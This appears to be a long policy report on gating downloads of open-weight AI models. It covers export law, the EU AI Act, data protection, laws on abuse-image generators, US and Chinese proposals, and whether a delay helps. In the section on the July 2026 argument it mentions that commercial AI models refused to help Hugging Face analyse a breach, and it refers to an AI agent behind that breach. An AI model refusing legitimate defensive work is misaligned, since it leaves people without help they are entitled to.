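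The main legal dispute is whether using a closed model involves an export at all. Anthropic's customers send questions and receive answers, but never the weights. The Bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a "release" of it unless the technology is actually revealed. Commerce could respond that a customer who collects enough answers can use them to train a similar model, which is known as distillation. Harvard Law Review doubts that this argument would succeed. The deemed-export rule doesn't cover giving a foreigner a finished program, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it.

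A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June. A week later, Commerce told Anthropic in a letter that a licence was "no longer required" (quoted in Cyber Security News, 2026), so the courts have less reason to settle the question.

Gated downloads mostly avoid this dispute because the recipient gets the weights themselves. According to the Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release of technology. A letter like the one in June would therefore have a firmer legal basis against a gated download than the June letter had against Anthropic. The developer would have to stop approving foreigners immediately, but copies already abroad would keep working.

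The government would have a weaker case against a model that anyone can already download, because export regulations don't cover published technology. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have used this defence. The defence seems better suited to open-weight developers, since Anthropic had sold access to its models without publishing the weights. To keep an open-weight model from foreigners, Commerce would have to act before the weights were released.

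### A precedent from encryption

The US government has regulated downloads before. Under rules that the Commerce Department introduced at the end of 1996, putting strong encryption software on a website that foreigners could reach counted as exporting it, unless the host took adequate precautions. The rules described three: the host had to verify from its address that every computer requesting the software was in the United States, tell the person requesting it that export controls applied, and have them acknowledge that they understood this.

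A gate on Hugging Face could do all three today with an IP lookup, a notice and a tick box. It would have the same weaknesses, since users can get around the address check with a VPN and the acknowledgement depends on their honesty.

Even before the 1996 rules, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked similar questions of people who wanted PGP, a program for encrypting email. Copies soon reached Europe anyway. In 1997 PGP's supporters also exported its source code legally by taking it abroad on paper, since export rules did not cover printed books, and volunteers scanned it back into a computer. This would be impractical for a modern language model, which would fill tens of millions of pages, but digital copies can still get abroad despite restrictions, as PGP's did.

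The government then relaxed the rules, exempting many products from download screening in January 2000. In October a further rule in the Federal Register (2000) lifted the mandatory access controls on programs that were free of charge and had public source code. American companies were losing foreign sales and programmers were challenging the controls in court, so these changes don't prove that the checks had failed.

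A narrower version survives in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.17 Export of encryption source code and object code software*, which applies to certain encryption products that are not publicly available. The host must check whether computers outside the United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom have foreign-government addresses, such as those ending in ".gouv" or ".mil". Downloaders must confirm that the software isn't for a government user. A foreign official who downloads the software at home and gives this confirmation would pass both checks.

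This rule helps companies follow the law by describing what precautions are enough. Developers of gated AI models have no such list. A developer that checks email addresses and locations cannot be sure that the Bureau would accept these checks as enough if a blacklisted organisation got the weights.

### When does a gate cost the EU exemption?

The European Union's AI Act, which has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, partly exempts open-source developers. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* explains that they do not have to produce certain technical documentation or provide information to companies that build on the model. They must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

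To qualify, a developer has to release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, change and distribute it. The developer must also publish the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain these conditions. They are not binding, but the Commission enforces this part of the Act, so developers have good reason to follow them.

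Under the guidelines, anyone interested should be able to obtain the model freely, but a developer can take reasonable safety and security measures, such as verifying users. These measures must not discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin.

| Gate or licence | Probable effect on the exemption |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download after confirming an email address | Keeps it |
| Anyone can download after an identity check | Keeps it, if the check is a reasonable safety measure |
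| The developer picks a few dozen laboratories | Loses it, since the weights are not public |
| Only researchers or non-commercial users may use the model | Loses it |
| Recipients may not redistribute the weights | Loses it |
| People must pay for access | Loses it |
| The developer refuses applicants from certain countries | Uncertain; depends on the reason |

Requiring users to identify themselves does not by itself disqualify a developer from the exemption. But most of the restricted releases meant to keep weights within a small group would not have qualified. AlphaFold 3 and Meta's first LLaMA would have failed because their terms limited recipients to non-commercial work. Llama's later licences would also fail, because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta.

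A developer that loses the exemption can still legally release its model, but it has to write the documents and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. Those requirements might deter a university laboratory but would be a small expense for a company like Meta.

Gating the most capable models doesn't affect whether they are exempt, because the Act already excludes models with "systemic risk" from the exemption. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold for 4E091, poses such a risk. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks whether the weights are open or closed. These are also the models that developers are most likely to want to gate. The exemption therefore matters mainly for mid-sized models and specialised versions of them.

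The Act puts these duties on the model's provider, which under the guidelines is normally the developer that uploads the model, not the host that stores it. Hosts have separate duties under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires them to let people report illegal content and can make them liable if they know about it and leave it up.

### What data-protection law requires

A host that checks identities must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) if it is based in the EU or serves people there. The United Kingdom has kept nearly the same rules. Both sets of rules also cover ordinary request logs, because an IP address is personal data when the host has a realistic way to find out whose it is.

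The host or developer first needs a legal ground for collecting the data. For an access list, this would probably be its legitimate interest in preventing misuse, weighed against the applicants' interest in privacy. It may collect only what it needs for that purpose. A developer could more easily justify requiring a passport for a dangerous biological model than for a speech recogniser. Automatically comparing an applicant's selfie with their passport needs a stronger ground because the GDPR gives extra protection to biometric data. If the developer relies on consent, it should offer another way to apply, or the consent may not count as freely given.

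The organisation must also tell applicants how long it will keep their data, or how it will decide. ConductAtlas found no explicit time limit in Hugging Face's privacy policy. The GDPR requires organisations to delete data once they no longer need it, but sets no number of days. This rule is awkward for a gate meant to trace leaks, because a leak could happen years after the download. A developer could probably justify keeping the recipient's name and the result of the check for as long as the model is sensitive, but not the passport image.

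An approved user can ask for deletion too. The developer can refuse if it needs the record for legal claims, for example to enforce the licence. It would have less reason to keep a rejected applicant's details, though it might need some of them to recognise a repeat application.

Replacing names with hashes helps only partly. In September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that coded data can be personal for the organisation that can decode it but not for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. Hugging Face made the hashes in its paid request log, so they remain personal data for the company. A developer that receives only the log might fall outside the rules, but probably not if it also holds a gated model's access list and can match the two by time and country.

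If someone steals the records, the organisation must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours of discovering the theft, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Fines for breaking the GDPR's basic principles can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A host can protect itself most cheaply by not keeping the documents.

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, but some states regulate particular kinds of data. Illinois, for example, requires companies to get written consent before they scan someone's face. Federal law also affects when police can get download records. If a model host counts as a provider under the Stored Communications Act, as it probably does for users who store files there, police can use a subpoena to get a user's name and the times and network addresses of their connections. Police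 can also tell the host to preserve records for 90 days while they seek an order, but the host can't preserve logs it has already deleted.

### Models made for abuse

Downloading certain AI models can now be a crime in England and Wales. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* explains that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to create, possess or distribute a "CSA image generator", meaning a program or service made with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. The Act also criminalises generators of non-consensual intimate images of adults.

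The offence depends on what a model was made for rather than what it can do. It covers a small add-on file that someone trained to produce abuse images, but not a general image generator that a criminal could misuse. Many models with vague descriptions, like those that Hawkins and colleagues found, fall between these two cases. The paper treats how to tell whether a model is specialised for abuse as an open technical question.

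This makes download records more valuable. Possessing an illegal generator is itself an offence, and a record of downloading one is evidence of possession, though prosecutors would still have to connect the account to a person.

Courts might also apply older laws to models. British and American guidance already treats data that someone can convert into an illegal image, such as a zip file, as equivalent to the image. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* notes that the comparison fits weights poorly, because a zip file contains a particular set of images, while a model can produce countless images without containing them in the same sense. If courts accepted the comparison anyway, a host could have to treat some weights as illegal images.

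Hosts also need to find out what a suspicious model does, but testing it could create illegal images. The 2026 Act lets the British government authorise organisations to run such tests, but the scheme was not yet operating when the paper appeared. The United States has no equivalent.

US federal law deals with images more than models. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Platforms must also report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it. No federal offence covers making the tools. Some states go further:

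| State | What the law prohibits |
|---|---|
| Texas | Developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material |
| Tennessee | Knowingly making, possessing or distributing tools designed for that purpose |
| Minnesota | Letting users of a website, software or other service "nudify" images of identifiable people |

Minnesota's law exempts services that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user. It might therefore treat a page that offers only weights differently from one where visitors can upload a photograph and try the model in the browser, even if both use the same files. Hugging Face's chief executive at first made a similar distinction in the GPT-4chan case.

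### Proposals in Washington and Beijing

Most measures that would directly restrict open-weight models are still proposals. In the United States, the debate is largely about Chinese models. Tech Policy Press reports that some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on these models in retaliation for Chinese companies' alleged distillation of American models. Lawfare describes talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models.

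Liability for hosting would affect Hugging Face far more than any law now in force, because so many of its downloads are of Alibaba's Qwen models. To comply, a host would have to remove the models or know for certain who made each one, including renamed derivatives. Just Security points out that export controls on American open models would instead force developers to run know-your-customer checks, which would end open access.

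Congress is considering three main proposals on frontier AI, which Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator that could block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require approval before an advanced model is released, which could keep open weights from reaching a host. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for some harm their models cause. None of these headline measures would require anyone to vet people who download a model. For now, the White House runs a voluntary review of frontier models, and Cooley cites reports that it doesn't apply to open-weight ones.

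On 16 October 2026, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website, app or API. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

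As in the United States, a gated release could therefore face stricter treatment than an open one. Z.AI gave vetted partners early access to GLM-5.3 before the weights were public. If a Chinese developer sent foreign partners a model that used a listed technology before releasing the weights publicly, the exemption for public technology would presumably not apply. The list isn't final, but ChinaTalk reported in October that until it takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

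### One gate, several legal systems

A host that applies the same download restrictions everywhere can face conflicting demands. If the US Commerce Department ordered an American developer to refuse all foreigners, European applicants would lose access because of their nationality, and the developer might no longer meet the EU's conditions for open-source treatment. It would then have to prepare the documents that the EU waives for open-source models. It would also need to collect passports to enforce the order, which would increase its duties under the GDPR.

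The table covers a host that stores models for developers and lets them restrict downloads. Under US export law, both the developer that approves an applicant and the host that sends the file have reason to check that the download is allowed.

| Jurisdiction | What the host may do | What it must do | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Serve published weights without identifying anyone | Keep gated weights that fall under the EAR from embargoed countries and blacklisted organisations; report child abuse material it learns of; remove intimate images on valid request | A sudden order like the one in June; prosecution under state laws on abuse tools |
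| European Union | Verify users for safety reasons | Limit, protect and eventually delete personal data; handle reports of illegal content | GDPR fines; liability for illegal content it knows about and leaves up |
| England and Wales | Host general-purpose image generators | Take reasonable steps to remove abuse images it knows about; follow data-protection law | Criminal liability for distributing a model made for abuse |
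| China (partly a draft) | Offer foreigners models that are already public | Register exports of listed technologies in advance | Needing a licence to send unpublished weights to approved foreigners |

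## Does gating help if other hosts and other models stay open?

A gate reduces misuse only if the people it blocks can't get the same model elsewhere or do the same thing with a different model. With most general-purpose models they can do both, so the gate mainly delays them. A gate can reduce misuse more when no free model matches the restricted one, but a comparable free model usually appears before long.

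Suppose a gate turns away 1,000 people who would all have succeeded in misusing a model. Of these, 700 find an ungated copy and succeed anyway. Another 200 switch to a weaker free model, and half of them succeed with it. The remaining 100 give up. The gate has stopped 200 of the 1,000. If there were no ungated copies, and the 700 switched or gave up in the same proportions as the other 300, the gate would stop about 667. If the free model were also as good as the original, the gate would stop only the roughly 333 who gave up.

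### The same model on another host

In May 2025, pressure from payment companies led Civitai, a site for sharing image generators and add-on files for them, to ban models that imitate real people. Before the models disappeared, a group of users organised to copy them. In July the technology news site 404 Media reported that Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 of them.

That figure measures only part of the displacement because it leaves out how many people downloaded the models after they moved. Hawkins and colleagues had earlier counted 34,439 celebrity-tagged models on Civitai. If the two groups are roughly comparable, about 15% of the banned models reappeared in the known archive. People who save models probably start with the popular ones, so that 15% could account for a much larger share of past downloads. Other copies may have gone uncounted to private groups.

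Gorwa and Veale say hosting sites have lowered technical barriers for hundreds of thousands of people, so losing the most convenient site may still have put off some casual users. Nobody seems to have measured how many gave up.

Civitai's users could save the models because the site had let anyone download them until then. Similarly, if a developer gates a model after a month of open release, outsiders have already had a month to download it. If the developer gates the model from the first day, outsiders can't copy the files until an approved recipient leaks them or shares them under a licence that allows it, as Llama's does.

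### How far behind are the free models?

People who can't get a gated model may instead use the best model that anyone can download. No regularly updated index seems to compare gated models with ungated ones, but several estimates compare closed models with open-weight ones.

The best open-weight models lag by four months on average. Since January 2026, that lag has amounted to eight points on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Hugging Face's latest quarterly report gives a shorter lag of two and a half months, according to Clubic's *Après l'attaque par des agents IA*. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so its figure warrants some caution.

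| Estimate | What it compares | How far open models lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Hugging Face, reported by Clubic in December 2026 | Best open and proprietary models | 2.5 months |

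The general gap between open and closed models has barely changed in a year, although both have improved. It is wider in cybersecurity, where a gate might matter more. These figures are averages or snapshots. The gap grows when a closed-model company releases something better and shrinks when a strong open model comes out, so a developer can't count on a gap of exactly four months.

At most, gating can withhold roughly the capabilities that closed models have and open models lack. In October the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index was Z.AI's GLM-5.3, so gating a weaker model would keep little hacking ability from anyone. If a developer gated a model as good as the best closed ones, the people it turned away could probably get a similar model within about half a year.

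Free models also come from developers in several countries, and no single government can control them all. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads by August 2025 and led by more than 400 million in March 2026. American companies also keep releasing free models. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was available on Hugging Face on its launch day and was the site's most popular model by early December.

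*Beyond the Binary* compares Anthropic's closed model Opus 4 with DeepSeek's updated R1, which was free to download. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. R1 scored higher on an index of general ability, but the index didn't measure help with weapons, so the score doesn't prove that R1 was equally dangerous. Still, keeping Opus 4 closed could not stop people from using R1.

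### The argument in July 2026

The debate intensified in July 2026, when the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that nearly matched the best American ones. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Kimi K3 also prompted technology companies to organise to defend open weights.

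The companies set out their case in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, co-wrote it, and Microsoft says more than 270 companies and organisations have signed it. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they argue that open models lower costs, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and let many more people look for flaws. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". The letter doesn't discuss gated downloads or specify a capability level at which developers should withhold weights.

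Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He instead wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but does not specify there what should happen to a model that fails.

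Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, several other signatories rent out computers to run them on, and Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with them. Their arguments therefore need checking against independent evidence.

One such argument is about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories say defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. The July break-in at Hugging Face supports them, since commercial models refused to analyse the attack, so the company turned to an open-weight model. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser quoted by Fortune, concluded there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue".

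But the incident is better evidence against refusing legitimate defenders than against vetting them. Hugging Face needed a capable model on its own computers, and a developer could have approved the company for a gated one beforehand. Advance approval would not help a small organisation that had not thought to apply before an attack.

Amodei doubts that defenders have the advantage in every field, and gives biology as the main example. An attacker might use a capable model to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Amodei and the signatories could both be right about different fields. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, but making a vaccine and giving it to millions of people takes far longer.

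### Is restriction futile?

Restrictions may stop only the people who obey them. The AI reporter Tony Peng argues that an American ban on open weights would cut off legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the files.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that most people get weights from a host such as Hugging Face or run them on large American cloud services, and that a US ban could reach both. MacCarthy opposes banning open models in general but would ban any model, open or closed, that failed a safety assessment. Some people would still obtain banned weights, as some people get illegal guns or stolen credit cards, but ordinary companies and users would mostly avoid them.

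Copyright infringement, which MacCarthy also mentions, is a better comparison than guns, because weights can be copied at almost no cost, while a gun has to be made and delivered. Copyright laws have not stopped determined people from finding free films, but they have made copying less convenient and kept it out of most legitimate businesses. A ban on weights could similarly reduce casual misuse, but it probably wouldn't stop a well-funded group.

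MacCarthy accepts that American law cannot reach foreign hosts, data centres and customers, and suggests cooperation on narrow risks, particularly with China. The American and Chinese governments were due to begin talks on AI safety in September 2026. Amodei also thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible, since China has its own interest in preventing them. Without such an agreement, a developer in one country can release without restrictions the kind of model that a developer in another country has gated.

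*Beyond the Binary* recommends verified access only for models above defined risk thresholds, with government AI safety institutes developing the thresholds and the tests. It also recommends sandboxes, in which researchers can experiment with a model without receiving its weights. Under the paper's proposal, developers would pay to run either system.

Such a threshold could be based on a model's own capabilities or on what it adds to those already freely available. If it is based on the model's own capabilities, a developer might have to keep vetting people long after they could download an equally capable model elsewhere. If it is based on what the model adds, one careless release would remove the reason for everyone else's gates, so the least cautious developer would set the standard. A compromise would be to set the threshold by capability but review each gate whenever a comparable ungated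 model appears. That would end pointless vetting but would not remove the incentive to release first.

### What lawful users lose

Gates exclude some people who would have used a model well. Irene Solaiman, who leads public policy at Hugging Face, told a TechCrunch podcast that the platform has to be permissive because it wants a hobbyist in a basement with no institution to be able to contribute, according to InternetUA's *Три атаки на платформи ШІ* (2026). At least nine AI development platforms reported a break-in in October 2026. Solaiman worries that repeated attacks will push open platforms to restrict themselves just as they have gained public support, according to Clubic.

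Solaiman is mostly concerned about limits on who may publish models or use certain features, and only indirectly about downloads. Platforms also have other ways to protect themselves. Hugging Face now replaces its administrators' access tokens more often, so a stolen one soon stops working, and it has tightened its network controls and monitoring. GitHub has limited how long tokens last on npm, its registry of JavaScript software. Solaiman acknowledges that some platforms can't afford the monitoring. Those platforms are the most likely to choose a simple rule, such as admitting only verified members, even though it would exclude a larger number of honest people.

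A gate adds to the barriers that people in excluded countries already face. Solaiman argues in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* that publishing a model gives people practical access only if they can afford to run it, have the technical skill to use it, and find it useful, for example because it works in their language. A laboratory without suitable chips gains little from an ungated download. Supervised use through a developer's API might be more practical than the weights, but the laboratory would then depend on a service that the developer or its government can switch off, as happened to Anthropic's foreign customers in June.

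Gates also make it harder to check scientific results. A researcher without access to the original model has to repeat the experiment on another one, and then can't tell whether a different result means the original was wrong or the models differ. Journals could ask developers to keep the exact version available and to approve qualified people who want to replicate published work. Medical researchers already work this way with controlled genetic data, though it slows them down. Even under such a system, a developer could still refuse a critic.

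Vetting also creates records about people who have done nothing wrong. In the earlier invented example, where 100 out of 3 million people intended to misuse a model, a host that checked everyone's identity would hold records on about 30,000 lawful users for each malicious one. A journalist investigating abusive image generators might reasonably object to a company or government knowing which models they had downloaded. The best answer is to check identities only for the few models that justify it, though a developer that wants to trace leaks of such a model still needs a list of recipients.

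### Who controls the hosts?

Giving hosts more responsibility for deciding who may download models also gives their owners more power. More than 200,000 companies use Hugging Face, according to Huang. If a law required hosts to vet downloaders, a site that large could pay for the staff and software, while a small competitor might have to close or stop hosting restricted models.

As of early December 2026, Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face but had not completed the purchase. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promises that the site will support models from every developer and that nobody will need Nvidia's hardware to use it. Jeff Boudier, Hugging Face's head of product, told Clubic that the purchase changes nothing for users.

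Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep downloads easy, because people who run models need chips. It also describes itself as the largest contributor of open models and data to the site, with more than 500 models of its own. But as the site's owner, it could gain from making a competitor's models harder to find or requiring extra checks for them, though there is no evidence that it plans to. When NDTV reported on the Justice Department's inquiry in October, nobody had announced a decision.

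Competition between hosts limits any one host's power. If Hugging Face treated a developer unfairly, the developer could move its files to another site, such as ModelScope. But people also avoid gates by getting the files elsewhere. A rule that made every host apply the same gate would be harder to avoid, but it would leave an unfairly rejected applicant with no other host to get the files from, so it would need an independent body to hear appeals.

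### Three kinds of model

Three typical cases show how the value of a gate depends on the alternatives.

| | General model with free equivalents | Specialised biological model | Frontier model held back for some months |
|---|---|---|---|
| People to vet | Possibly millions | Hundreds or thousands | A few dozen partners at first |
| Alternatives for those refused | Available immediately | Depends on the model | Probably within 4 to 7 months |
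| Main cost | Lost privacy and access for many lawful users | Slower research; exclusion of people without an institution | Everyone else has to wait |
| Likely benefit | Small | Potentially large if no equivalent is free | Time to prepare |

Gating a general model is hard to justify as a way to prevent misuse when free equivalents exist. Even if the gate worked perfectly, determined people could use another model that works about as well. The developer may still want a registration form so that it can warn users about flaws, but it doesn't need to check passports for that.

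A specialised biological model has fewer users, and most belong to institutions that can vouch for them, so vetting is easier to justify. The benefit still depends on whether a substitute exists. Biologists who could not get AlphaFold 3's weights had a freely available alternative within weeks. A gate would be more useful if the model were trained on data that few others have, or if all developers of similar models agreed to apply one.

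Gating only the specialised model might also miss part of the danger. *Beyond the Binary* compares two 2025 reports on AI and biology. The US National Academies of Sciences concluded that specialised design tools could not create a pandemic virus by themselves. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, looked mainly at general language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert performance in biology. Both found that an attacker would still need considerable expertise. A general model might supply some of it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. Models have become much more capable since then.

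The frontier model differs from the other two because its developer intends to release the weights eventually, so the gate only has to last long enough for other people to make good use of the delay.

### When is delay worth having?

Outsiders wait until the developer opens the gate, somebody leaks the weights, or a comparable free model appears, whichever comes first. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for nine months, but outsiders had a similar model after six. Meta's LLaMA leaked after a week. If free models stay six to seven months behind the leading ones in cybersecurity, gating a leading hacking model for a year will probably delay attackers by only about half that time.

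A six-month delay can still be valuable in cybersecurity. Suppose trusted partners use a gated model to find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software and can fix 150 a month. After six months they have fixed 900, so attackers who then get a similar model will find far fewer. People who never had access to the model also benefit, as long as they install the updates. If the partners could fix only 20 a month, 880 flaws would remain, and the delay would help much less.

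The July attack gave defenders a rough deadline of this kind. The OpenAI models involved were still in internal testing, with their safeguards switched off. Open models are three to six months behind, by the common estimate reported in Perrigo's *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026). Experts cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) expected open models to be able to replicate the attack within months. Companies that repaired their systems in the meantime would be safer, even though nobody could prevent those models from arriving.

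A short delay is much less useful against a biological attack if preparing a defence takes years. If a vaccine programme needed three years, a six-month gate would cover only a sixth of that time. The developer of a model that posed such a risk would have to consider keeping the weights private indefinitely or removing the dangerous knowledge before release. *Beyond the Binary* accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release.

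Some harms, such as fraud and the creation of abusive images, happen continually, so delaying a tool that makes them easier can spare some victims even if nobody uses the time to prepare. The delay helps only if the tool is substantially better than what criminals already have, and free image generators have been good enough for abuse for years.

A developer can therefore plan to keep a model gated until a particular task is done, such as fixing the flaws its partners have found. If a comparable free model appears before then, gating no longer holds attackers back. It may even slow the repairs, because defenders outside the partner group would still be waiting for access.
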